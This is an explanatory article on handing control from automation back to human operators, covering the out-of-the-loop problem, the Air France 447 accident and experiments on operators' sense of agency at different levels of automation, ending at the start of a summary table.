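# Handing control from automation to human operators: what to tell them, when and through which channel

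## Why operators who supervise automation struggle to take back control

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, a control computer keeps a chemical reactor within its temperature limits, and a driving system steers a car and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Most such systems still have an operator, such as a pilot, driver or plant technician, who watches the machine and takes over when it cannot handle a situation. Taking over is often harder than the designers assumed, and the operator often has more difficulty than someone who had been doing the work all along.

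The designer of an automated system decides how much of the work the operator still does. Control work has four steps: detecting the need for a response, deciding on the response, setting the controls for it, and executing it. The level of automation is the number of these steps that the machine performs. A pilot flying by hand performs all four. With a simple autopilot, the pilot still spots a storm, picks a new heading and dials it in, and the machine flies the turn. At the highest level, the machine performs every step and the pilot watches. Designers long assigned each task entirely to either the person or the computer. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored the levels in between, which researchers had begun to discuss as a way of keeping operators involved.

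### From acting to watching

In *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012) argue that automation changes the operator's work from controlling to supervising. They reject the view, often held by developers, that the machine takes on some of the work and simply leaves the person with less to do. Automation also cuts pilots off from the moment-to-moment behavior of the aircraft because the equipment gives little indication of what it is doing. As a result, an operator who has been supervising is less able to notice a fault, understand it and take over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

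Researchers usually offer three explanations. Vigilance declines because people are bad at watching for things that almost never happen. Operators also become complacent, which means they trust a reliable machine too much and stop checking it. Finally, they lose situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. All three explanations can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, a loud alarm may help an operator whose attention has drifted, but it does much less for an alert operator who doesn't know what the machine was doing.

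In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic statement of the problem, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them with automation, but still leave them whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. This gives operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, including rare and difficult interventions that they get little chance to practice.

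Bainbridge described how automation erodes several kinds of skill. Manual skill fades with disuse, especially the judgment of how much to move a control and when. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. An operator whose skill has faded has to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

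Supervising automation also weakens operators' knowledge of the process, because people best recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant's state. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who must take over at once has to act without it.

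Monitoring automation is difficult. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously." Written procedures cannot cover every case either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point beyond automation, arguing that designers tend to treat human variability as a liability, though few of their training programs and procedures would work without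 it.

Bainbridge argues from scattered studies, mostly of process plants and flight decks. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of the problem experimentally. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to make or recommend decisions, and varied how much control the person kept. When the system failed, people took longer to decide what to do after a fully automated period than after working manually, and the slower decisions went with lower situation awareness. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since someone who only follows a computer's choices does not have to work through the information behind them. They inferred this from the pattern of results, and the task was a laboratory one with little at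 stake. But skills fade little during a single experiment, so faded skills are unlikely to be the whole explanation for why operators struggle to take back control.

Operators who supervise automation have trouble both detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in, according to slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation safety investigators, the BEA, reconstructs its last minutes from the flight recorders. The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, at night, with the autopilot and the autothrust (automatic control of engine power) engaged. At around 2:02 UTC the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots.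 Six minutes later they turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar. They were supervising the automation in the ordinary way, selecting a heading for the autopilot to fly.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The flight control computers rejected them and switched from "normal law," in which software keeps the aircraft within safe limits, to "alternate law," which has no stall protection.

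So the pilots took over much more than the autopilot's routine work. The aircraft was in turbulence, close to the upper limit of its altitude and speed range, and had no reliable airspeed reading. Its controls now responded unfamiliarly in roll (tilting from side to side) but almost as usual in pitch (nose up or down). For the first few seconds, engine power was locked below what level flight required.

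A visual warning and the "cavalry charge" sound announced the disconnection. The aircraft rolled to the right for about two seconds before the pilot flying, the copilot in the right seat, said "I have the controls" and began to correct the roll. He moved the sidestick almost from stop to stop while pulling the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds.

The A330's computers had detected the inconsistent speeds, but no display identified this fault to the crew. The aircraft's central screen, the ECAM, lists failures and the actions they require, and crews are trained to read it as soon as the flight path is under control. It showed the consequences of the fault: autopilot off, autothrust off, alternate law, protections lost. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which in BEA's view could lead crews to suppose that flying too fast was the main risk. Eleven seconds after the disconnection,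 the other copilot had worked out part of the problem for himself and said, "we've lost the speeds." Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, in which the crew switches off the automatic guidance and flies at known values of pitch and thrust.

The aircraft climbed toward 38,000 feet and lost speed. The other copilot asked several times for a descent, and the pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. Meanwhile, the flight director, a pair of green crossbars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer, disappeared several times. When it reappeared, it sometimes indicated a climb.

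At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound, and it continued for 54 seconds. In a stall the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot flying applied full power and kept pulling up. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and at almost the same moment the warning stopped. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the system treats the angle of the airflow as invalid, and without that angle it gives no warning. The warning was therefore silent deep in the stall and came back when the pilot flying lowered the nose, because the measurements became valid again. He seems to have reacted at least twice by pulling up. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

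The BEA found similar reactions in seventeen comparable events on other flights. Pilots rarely called for the airspeed procedure, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. The factors the BEA listed for the accident included the lack of a clear display of the airspeed inconsistency, a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, and the startle effect, which undermined cooperation between the copilots.

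The out-of-the-loop problem is not on that list. It comes from a later interpretation, found for example in ANR's *Mediated AGency for human machine Interface Conception and evaluation* (2015), the summary of a research project that Berberian coordinated. The summary groups flight 447 with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and a trading firm's $400 million software failure in 2012, as cases in which supervisors were helpless once the automation failed.

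The interpretation is only partly right. Declining vigilance and complacency explain little here, although BEA did remark that concentration is lower in cruise and that the contrast between a quiet cruise and a sudden alarm helps to explain the pilots' surprise. The voice recording shows no sign of drowsiness, and the copilots had been discussing the turbulence ahead and had just changed course because of the weather. They noticed the disconnection at once but could not understand it. Closer attention beforehand would hardly have helped, because the speed readings had gone wrong only about a second earlier. The wild roll inputs do resemble those of Bainbridge's operator, who sets the process swinging. But these pilots had not lost the skill of flying by hand at high altitude so much as never had the chance to learn it. For designers, the lesson is that a takeover can fail even with an alert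 crew if the displays omit the one fact that would explain the others.

### The terms of a handover

Flight 447 also shows why a few terms need exact definitions. A handover is the transfer of control from the machine to the operator. A takeover request is the signal for the operator to take control. The time budget runs from that signal to the moment by which the operator must be in control, and the takeover time runs from the same signal to the operator's first deliberate control input. On flight 447 the alarm sounded after the autopilot had already disconnected, so the time budget was practically zero. The takeover time was about two seconds. Judged by takeover time alone, the handover was a success, yet the aircraft crashed, so takeover time is not enough to judge a handover.

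In cars, the handover is becoming a planned event. Under conditional automation, which the standards body SAE International calls Level 3, the driver may do other things while the car drives itself but must be ready to take over on request. At Level 2, the driver must still watch the road. Because Level 3 allows drivers to be out of the loop, it relies heavily on the takeover request to bring them back.

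The sense of agency, or felt control, is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. At about 2:11:38 the pilot flying said, "I don't have control of the plane at all." BEA found that the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout the flight, but the stalled aircraft no longer responded to those inputs as expected. Psychologists disagree about where felt control comes from, but experiments suggest that it weakens as automation increases. Berberian and colleagues believe that studying it will help to explain the out-of-the-loop problem. This is a hypothesis, and it does not establish whether an operator who feels more in control also takes over better.

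If displays can help, the designer has four choices to make about them. The first is content, which can be the system's state, the cause of a fault, or the action it is about to take. The second is quantity, or how much the system shows at once. On flight 447, messages on the ECAM's seven lines displaced one another so quickly that reading them used up attention the pilots needed for the flight path.

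Timing is when the information arrives. The icing of the probes on flight 447 left almost no room for advance notice, whereas a driving system can give minutes of notice before its stretch of highway ends. The channel is the sense through which the information arrives, and flight 447 had problems with sight, hearing and touch. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The stall warning had no visual counterpart because the computers could no longer calculate the stall speed for display, and BEA cites studies in which people favor what they see when sight and hearing conflict. The airframe was also shaking, as it does near a stall, but the pilots had been trained to associate such shaking also with flying too fast.

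## What makes people feel in control, and what this implies for a display

A pilot who turns an aircraft by hand intends the turn, moves the sidestick and sees the horizon tilt. The feeling of control builds up along this chain from intention to action to effect. When the autopilot flies the same turn, the horizon still tilts, but the pilot hasn't moved anything and may not even have thought of turning. A display meant to restore some of that feeling has to make up for the missing parts of the chain, and psychologists have several theories about which parts matter.

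### Prediction and result

According to the comparison model, when the brain sends a movement command, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will look and feel like. It then compares the prediction with what the person senses. If the two match, the person experiences the movement and its effect as their own. If they don't, the person feels as if something else has interfered.

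People may be unable to tickle themselves because the brain tones down sensations it has predicted. Berberian and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved their left hand and a robotic device turned the movement into a touch on their right palm. The touch felt more ticklish as the researchers increased the device's lag, up to 300 milliseconds, or rotated the path of the touch further, up to 90 degrees. This fits the explanation, but the participants rated ticklishness, not how much in control they felt.

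An operator who only watches sends no movement command, so the brain has no copy of a command from which to predict the resulting movement. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) compare working with an advanced machine to acting together with another person in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*. People have no access to a partner's movement commands either, so they have to predict from what they see and know. A display could supply the prediction. If it shows "right turn, heading 120" before the turn begins, the pilot can check the aircraft's movement against it. The model therefore suggests that a system should announce its actions before it carries them out, and precisely enough for the operator to notice a mismatch.

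People feel in control partly because they predict what their action will do, and partly because they work out afterwards whether they caused what happened. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes an experiment in which a key press was either likely or unlikely to produce a tone. The experiment measured felt control indirectly through intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived interval between a voluntary action and its effect. When the tone was likely, signs of binding appeared even on trials where no tone came, so a strong prediction was enough. When the tone was unlikely, binding appeared only if it came. An operator who gets unreliable announcements may likewise need to see clearly what the machine actually did.

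### The ease of choosing

Felt control can also rise while a person is still choosing what to do. In experiments, a cue too brief to notice appears just before the person presses a key. When the cue matches the key, people report more control over what follows, although they don't respond faster. Chambon and Haggard (2012) concluded that the feeling depends on how easily people select the action, not on how well they perform the movement. Pagliari and colleagues also describe a later experiment in which a matching cue made people feel more in control only when the key press had an unexpected effect.

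In this experiment, an easy choice made people feel more in control of an effect they had not foreseen. Takeovers often begin with something unexpected, so a display that makes it easy to choose between two headings might make a pilot feel more in control without improving the choice.

Pagliari and colleagues suggest that explaining a machine's action in advance resembles this effect, since the explanation also arrives before the outcome. The analogy is loose because participants in these experiments chose their own key presses, while a supervising operator often has no choice to make. The analogy applies best to systems in which the operator selects or approves the machine's next action.

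### Weighing the evidence

Researchers used to disagree about whether felt control comes mainly from signals inside the body or from outside circumstances. Moore, Tang and Cioffi (2020), in *Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency*, describe a growing consensus that both contribute. According to the theory that Limerick and colleagues set out, people weight each cue by its reliability. In the standard mathematical form of this idea, the weight of cue *i* is

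w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

where σ_i² is the variance of the cue, or how noisy it is. Suppose that a signal from the muscles has a variance of 1 and something the person sees has a variance of 4. The muscle signal then gets a weight of 0.8 and the visual cue 0.2. Without the muscle signal, the visual cue gets all the weight.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a display might matter more to someone supervising than to someone steering. They also illustrate how a display could lose its influence if its announcements are often wrong, since noisy cues deserve little weight. The operator also has another, very reliable cue in knowing that the autopilot is on.

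Knowing who acted may not determine how in control an operator feels. Limerick and colleagues distinguish the *feeling* of agency, which is immediate and unreflective, from the *judgment* of agency, which is a considered conclusion about who did something. A pilot can correctly judge that the autopilot made a turn and still feel involved in it to a greater or lesser degree.

### Wegner's three conditions

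Wegner and Wheatley (1999) argue in *Apparent Mental Causation* that people feel they move their own arms and legs because they think about a movement, see it happen, and infer that the thought caused it. They give the example of looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain limb is about to move, just before it does. If this happened again, they argue, you would start to feel that you were moving the limb.

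The inference depends on three conditions: priority (the thought comes just before the action), consistency (the thought matches the action) and exclusivity (the action has no other apparent cause). You would not feel that you had moved a tree limb if it moved before you thought of it moving, if something else moved instead, or if someone else was shaking the tree.

Wegner and Wheatley tested priority with 51 students. Each student moved a computer pointer jointly with an accomplice, who posed as another participant. They moved it over a picture of about 50 small toys and stopped every 30 seconds or so. On some trials the accomplice forced the pointer to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the toy's name through headphones 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it, then rated how much they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100. Ratings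 were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after. At those two timings, students rated the forced stops about as highly as stops they had been free to make themselves, which averaged 56. The result is suggestive at best, because the accomplice often failed to force the stop and only 27 to 40 students gave usable ratings at each timing.

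A display that gives only early notice may not satisfy priority. Wegner and Wheatley argue that a plan made long in advance produces little felt control unless it comes back to mind just as the action begins. By this reasoning, a pilot who programmed a route before takeoff may feel little control over a turn three hours later, even though the aircraft is following the pilot's instructions. A reminder shortly before the turn could help.

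### The "helping hands" experiments

The closest laboratory parallel to supervising a machine is probably the set of experiments in *Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004). Each participant stood facing a mirror with both arms hidden under a smock. A second person stood behind, out of sight, and reached forward through the sleeves, so that this person's gloved hands appeared where the participant's own would normally be. The second person then followed recorded instructions, such as "wave hello with your right hand." Some participants heard the instructions through headphones and some heard nothing. Afterwards they rated how much they had felt they were controlling and willing the movements, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

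In the first experiment, with 33 participants, those who heard the instructions rated their feeling of control over the arms at 3.00 on average, and those who heard nothing rated it at 2.05. Hearing the instructions did not make the arms look or feel significantly more like the participants' own.

The second experiment, with 137 participants, tested whether instructions had to match the arms' movements. Participants rated their feeling of control at 2.46 when the instructions matched, 1.77 when they did not, and 1.74 when there were no instructions. Mismatched instructions were therefore no worse than none for felt control, though ratings without instructions were already so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly have fallen. The mismatched instructions did make the arms more annoying. A system that announces one thing and does another may lose the benefit of the announcement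 and also irritate the operator.

The third experiment varied the timing of the instructions. Participants who heard each instruction three seconds early gave a rating of 2.55. Those who heard it three seconds late gave 1.71, about the same as the 1.82 of those who heard nothing. Participants who heard it at the same moment as the person behind them gave only 2.02, although this condition had worked in the earlier experiments. Wegner and colleagues found a clear advantage for hearing the instruction in time only when they pooled four groups. One of these made small copies of the movements under the smock and gave the highest rating, 2.87. Another group tapped their legs instead and still gave 2.32, so copying the movements helped but did not seem to be essential.

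The effect is fairly consistent but small. Even with the instructions, average ratings stayed below the middle of the scale. Some later studies using this method had few participants. *Ageing and agency* (2017), for example, compared 14 younger adults with 14 older ones.

### What a display cannot supply

Berberian and colleagues proposed using Wegner's three conditions to raise operators' felt control of highly automated systems. A display can meet two of them by putting the thought of an action into the operator's mind just before the action, and by making that thought match what the machine then does. It cannot meet the third, exclusivity, when the machine is plainly the cause. For example, a pilot who reads "right turn, heading 120" knows that the autopilot is about to make the turn.

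The helping-hands participants were in the same position, since they knew that someone was standing behind them. Wegner and colleagues did not vary this, but they thought it explained why the ratings were so low. Wegner and Wheatley describe another experiment with a rival cause. Students pressed keys to answer easy yes-or-no questions while an accomplice's fingers rested on top of theirs. They believed that the accomplice could hear the questions too, and that they were sensing the accomplice's tiny muscle movements. The accomplice heard nothing, and the students got 87% of the answers right, yet they gave the accomplice 37% of the credit. If people give others credit for things they did themselves, a message on a screen is unlikely to persuade them that they did what an autopilot did.

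To make operators feel in control, a designer could try to hide the machine's part, which raises ethical problems, or could give operators real authority. A small study by Berberian's group supports giving them real authority. Participants guided a semi-automatic robot around obstacles in a video game, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the authority over its movements. How much control they felt depended on their share of the authority and on how well the task went, but showing them the automation's intended commands made no difference. Other intention displays have had better results, so announcing the automation's intentions may still help, but the study suggests that this works best as an addition to real authority.

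### Which intention to show

An announcement can describe the same action in different ways. The philosopher Élisabeth Pacherie distinguishes three levels of intention. A distal intention is the overall goal, which may be abstract or far in the future. A proximal intention fits an action to the present situation. A motor intention guides the detailed movement as it happens.

When an aircraft is on a course that will bring it too close to another, the distal intention is to pass the other aircraft at a safe distance and continue to the destination. This leaves open whether to climb, descend or turn, so it prompts planning. The proximal intention that results is to turn right immediately onto a heading of 120 degrees and pass behind the other aircraft. For a pilot flying by hand, the motor intention is the moment-to-moment pressure on the sidestick, and the autopilot's counterpart is its commands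 to the control surfaces. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a machine can have intentions, but an autopilot does have a target, a selected maneuver and a stream of control commands, and a display can show any of them.

The levels differ in what they let the operator check. A goal such as "avoiding traffic" is consistent with a climb, a descent or a turn in either direction, so the pilot cannot use it to check whether the aircraft is flying the intended maneuver. The movements of the control surfaces are precise, but they come too late to help the pilot anticipate a turn and don't show its purpose. The flight director's crossbars, which at times indicated a climb on Air France flight 447, have a similar weakness because they show which way to steer but not why. The proximal intention looks like the best default because it is specific enough for the pilot to check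 and comes early enough for the pilot to anticipate the maneuver. The goal is worth adding when the maneuver alone would puzzle the operator, for example when the aircraft turns away from its destination.

Pagliari and colleagues report that in an aircraft-avoidance task by Le Goff and colleagues, messages about the system's immediate (proximal) intention raised felt control more than motor information alone. They leave tests of longer-term (distal) intentions to future work. In *Knowing the intention behind limb movements of a partner increases embodiment* (2022), two people shared a virtual body, each controlling one arm. They felt more agency over their partner's arm when they could see its target than when the target was hidden. Having the same target gave no clear further advantage over seeing it. Operators may therefore feel more involved if they can see a machine's immediate target,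 even if they don't share it.

The hierarchy also affects which part of the work to leave to the operator. Limerick and colleagues cite research by Kumar and Srinivasan (2014) in which control over the details of a movement stopped affecting the sense of agency once people controlled the goal. Pagliari and colleagues describe a semi-automatic system that preserved people's feeling of control when it helped with the path of a movement, but greatly weakened it when it helped with the goal. A pilot who chooses how to avoid the other aircraft and lets the autopilot fly the turn may therefore feel more in control than one who flies a turn the computer chose.

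### Control over decisions

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that research has concentrated on movements and their effects and neglected the decisions before them. Kong proposes three levels of agency. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing an effect in the world, and action-level agency is the experience of controlling one's body. Decision-level agency is the experience of forming an intention and committing to it, and it can occur without any movement, as when someone deliberately refrains from acting.

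Kong argues that deciding is itself a mental action. She cites an experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2021) in which people reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had. So a sense of agency does not seem to require a movement, though this experiment still involved an effect in the outside world.

Kong is mainly concerned with generative AI, which can shape people's choices while they are still making them. But the distinction also applies to supervisors, whose work consists largely of deciding to let the machine carry on. Suppose a pilot presses a button to accept a heading that the system has proposed. The pilot acted voluntarily and the aircraft turned as expected, so a questionnaire about actions and outcomes might not reveal a problem. The pilot may still not feel that the decision was their own. Wegner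 and Wheatley note that people tend to give more causal weight to earlier events in a chain than to later ones, and that repetition may strengthen this tendency. If so, a pilot who keeps approving proposals may come to feel that they only pass on the system's decisions. Stating a preference first, and then seeing how the system would carry it out, would give the pilot more reason to feel that the decision was theirs.

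Kong predicts, but has not shown, that suggestions from AI will lower people's sense of agency over their decisions while leaving outcome-based measures unchanged. This decision level of agency overlaps with Pacherie's distal and proximal intentions, and Kong presents it as clarifying existing theories rather than competing with them. To show that it is a separate kind of agency, researchers would have to change it without changing the others, and Kong suggests trying this by disrupting the brain areas involved in forming intentions. In the meantime, anyone evaluating a display can ask operators separately whether they chose the action and whether they controlled the result.

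### From explanation to acceptance

Pagliari and colleagues suggest that explaining a system's decisions makes the system more acceptable, largely by increasing users' sense of agency, or their feeling of being in control. This matters because people may switch off a system they do not accept, however good it is.

The studies that Pagliari and colleagues review support parts of this chain. In an experiment by Le Goff and colleagues, messages about the system's intentions increased both felt control and acceptance. Vantrepotte and colleagues found that people felt more in control and performed better when a system showed its confidence in each of two possible answers. But neither experiment, as Pagliari and colleagues describe them, tested the whole chain. Le Goff and colleagues varied the messages, so acceptance may have risen because people felt more in control, or because the messages made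 the system more predictable and people liked that.

In the second helping-hands experiment, a rubber band snapped against the wrist of the person behind the participant before and after the hand movements. Participants who had heard instructions matching the movements reported more control and showed a stronger skin response to the second snap. However, the correlation between felt control and the skin response was only 0.05, and Wegner and colleagues did not claim to have shown that feeling more in control caused the stronger response.

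A proper test of the chain from explanation to felt control to acceptance would have to change felt control while keeping the explanation the same, for instance by varying how much authority people have, and measure whether acceptance changes too. It would also have to show that explanations do little for acceptance when they leave felt control unchanged.

Even if the chain holds, it ends in acceptance, and an operator can accept a system without being able to take over from it. Pagliari and colleagues give reasons to think that felt control could help with taking over too. They cite evidence that people pay closer attention to events they control, and remember things better when they feel agency over them, so an operator who felt in control might watch the machine more closely. But a persuasive explanation could also encourage complacency, and Pagliari and colleagues warn against explanations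 that merely lead operators to accept what an algorithm proposes.

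## How the feeling of control changes with the level of automation

In some experiments, people felt a little less in control each time automation took over another step of their work. In others, they felt more in control when a computer did part of the work for them. The results differ partly because the machines took over different kinds of work, and partly because the researchers measured the feeling of control in different ways.

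### Ratings and intentional binding

Researchers can ask people to rate how much control they felt, for instance on a scale from 1 to 9. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them. Asking also interrupts the task, which is a problem when people are driving.

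Intentional binding avoids the question altogether. In the original experiment, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, had nine people watch a clock hand that went around once every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks of trials the participants pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been at that moment. In others they heard a tone and reported when it had sounded. These judgments gave a baseline for each event on its own. In further blocks each key press produced a tone 250 milliseconds (ms) later. People now placed the key press 15 ms later than in the baseline and the tone 46 ms earlier, so the two events moved toward each other:

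perceived interval = actual interval + shift of the tone − shift of the action

250 + (−46) − 15 = 189 ms

Involuntary movements had the opposite effect. The researchers used a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to make the participant's hand twitch, and a tone followed 250 ms later. People judged the twitch to be 27 ms earlier than it was and the tone 31 ms later, which stretched the perceived interval to 308 ms. When the pulse went to a part of the brain that doesn't move the hand, so that the device clicked but caused no twitch, the perceived interval was 249 ms.

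These shifts are small compared with the trial-to-trial variation in judgments of the same event, typically 57 to 89 ms, so each condition took 40 trials. The effect also shrank with a longer delay. In a second experiment with 12 students, the tone's perceived time shifted by 97 ms when the tone came 250 ms after the key press, but by only 11 ms when it came after 650 ms. Many later researchers, including those who study automation, dropped the clock and asked people to estimate the interval directly. This is easier for participants, but it can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of its effect has shifted.

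### Taking away one step at a time

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in a task that resembles supervision. The 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each watched an aircraft follow its route on a screen until another aircraft, marked with a red circle, appeared in the way. The participant or the automation then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button.

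At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, set it and pressed the button. At the second level, the computer chose the heading and the participant did the rest. At the third, the computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer did all three and the participant watched. The computer detected the conflict at all four levels, so even the lowest was not fully manual.

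A green light and a sound marked the moment the new heading took effect. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the maneuver had resolved the conflict. Participants then estimated the delay between their button press and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They did nine trials at each level and, after each set of nine, rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver.

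With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and rated their own part in the maneuver lower. Berberian and colleagues interpreted the longer estimates as a gradual loss of the feeling of control. They also correlated the two measures across the four levels for each participant, and the average correlation was −0.84.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks because it rests on four points per person, and any two quantities that both change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four levels. It doesn't show that someone who felt more in control on a given trial also perceived a shorter delay on that trial. Each person gave only one rating per level and could plainly see that the levels differed.

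At the highest level of automation, participants had no button to press, so they estimated the interval between the green light and the sound. Comparing this level with the others therefore mixes a change in automation with a change in what people were timing, and a light may be easier or harder to time than one's own button press. But this can't explain the whole result, because estimates also differed among the three lower levels, where participants pressed the same button after doing different work. That difference is the experiment's most valuable finding, since it suggests that choosing and setting a heading add to felt control even when the final action is identical.

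Automation made no significant difference to the estimates when the message came after 750 ms. Berberian and colleagues concluded that binding was absent at that delay, and suggested that each task has its own window in which binding occurs. They compared this to rats, which learn to avoid a food most readily when illness follows after a delay consistent with digestion rather than immediately. The idea is speculative and fits poorly with the earlier finding that binding fades within 650 ms. The experiment also had no neutral baseline, so it cannot show that binding was absent at 750 ms.

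Berberian and colleagues don't report how often the maneuvers succeeded at each level, so it is unclear whether the computer performed them better than the participants did.

### The same key press, with and without a prompt

*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) tested a much larger group, 180 people, on a much simpler task. Some participants pressed a key when they chose to, some pressed it after the computer alerted them, and some watched the computer trigger the event. A tone followed after 1,250 to 2,250 ms, and participants reproduced the interval by pressing the spacebar twice.

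On average, people who decided for themselves reproduced the interval 29 ms too short, those who acted on an alert 31 ms too long, and those who only watched 84 ms too long. The alerted participants pressed the key just as those who decided for themselves did, so the computer's alert alone seems to have weakened the effect. This fits the finding that the steps before the button press matter.

Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters while they did the task. The extra load made a difference only for those who acted on an alert, whose average error was 2 ms with two letters and 61 ms with eight. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that the memory task competed with the key press for mental resources. *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021), their companion experiment with delays of 500 to 1,500 ms, found the strongest binding with little automation and a light workload. A busy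 operator who acts on the machine's prompt may therefore feel less in control than one with less to do.

Given the workload result, distraction is not an obvious explanation for the shorter delay estimates in the aircraft experiment. People who have just chosen and set a heading might have less attention left for timing, but extra mental work made the alerted participants' estimates longer.

### Help that makes people feel more in control

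*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) found that assistance can have the opposite effect. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 ms, and the longer delays made it hard to steer. On half of the trials, the computer helped by ignoring any command that would have turned the dot away from the square when it was already heading roughly toward it.

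The help took away much of the students' control, as the computer discarded about 42% of their commands on assisted trials across the three delays. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was heading for the target. Yet students rated their control higher with help than without it when the delay was 400 or 700 ms. At 100 ms, the help made no difference to their ratings and didn't make them significantly faster.

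In a statistical model of the results, assistance had no direct link with felt control (a coefficient of 0.00) and was linked to it only through better performance (0.13). Students seem to have inferred, perhaps without noticing, that they were in control because the dot was going where they wanted. But a slow response lowers felt control even when the task goes well. With help at a 400 ms delay, students did about as well as they did unaided at 100 ms, but they felt less in control.

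A model of this kind can't prove that good results cause people to feel in control. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) came closer in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*. Their participants also steered a delayed dot to a target, but the target changed color unpredictably, and its color when the dot arrived determined whether the trial counted as a success. People did nearly the same thing on successful and failed trials, yet they reported feeling more in control of the dot on the successful ones.

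Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which help becomes too much. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the center of a moving bar. The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the center by a fixed percentage. If *a* is the level of automation and *e* is the error the person would have made alone, the error on the screen was

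e_shown = (1 − a) × e

At 90% automation, a participant whose steering was 100 pixels off saw the cursor only 10 pixels off. At full automation, the cursor stayed on the center however the participant moved the joystick.

At 33% automation, participants felt more in control than when they steered alone. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings of control did not differ significantly from those for steering alone, and at 95% and 100% they were lower. Participants' ratings of their own performance rose almost all the way to full automation. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution from the operator may be enough to maintain the sense of agency.

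The percentages describe how much error the computer removed, not how much of the work it did. Even at 90% automation, participants had to move the joystick continuously, because the cursor disappeared if they stopped for more than a second. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that an operator who does a tenth of the work will feel in control.

Ueda and colleagues didn't tell participants about the help, and they hid the cursor for the first five seconds so that nobody would see it start moving on its own. But Wen and colleagues' 2019 review cites a later experiment by another group in which people still felt more in control with help when they had been explicitly told about it.

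Ueda and colleagues recorded where the cursor would have gone without help, and it strayed further from the target as automation increased. Participants felt in control and thought they were doing well while their own steering got worse. This is worrying for anyone who may have to take over, because help that hides operators' mistakes keeps up their feeling of control but removes the information they would need to correct those mistakes. If the help had suddenly stopped, the error on the screen would have jumped by a factor of 1/(1 − a), where a is the level of automation. At 90% automation, that factor is 10. This danger led Bainbridge to ask for automation that fails obviously.

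### What the machine takes over

| Experiment | What the computer did | What the person still did | Felt control, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
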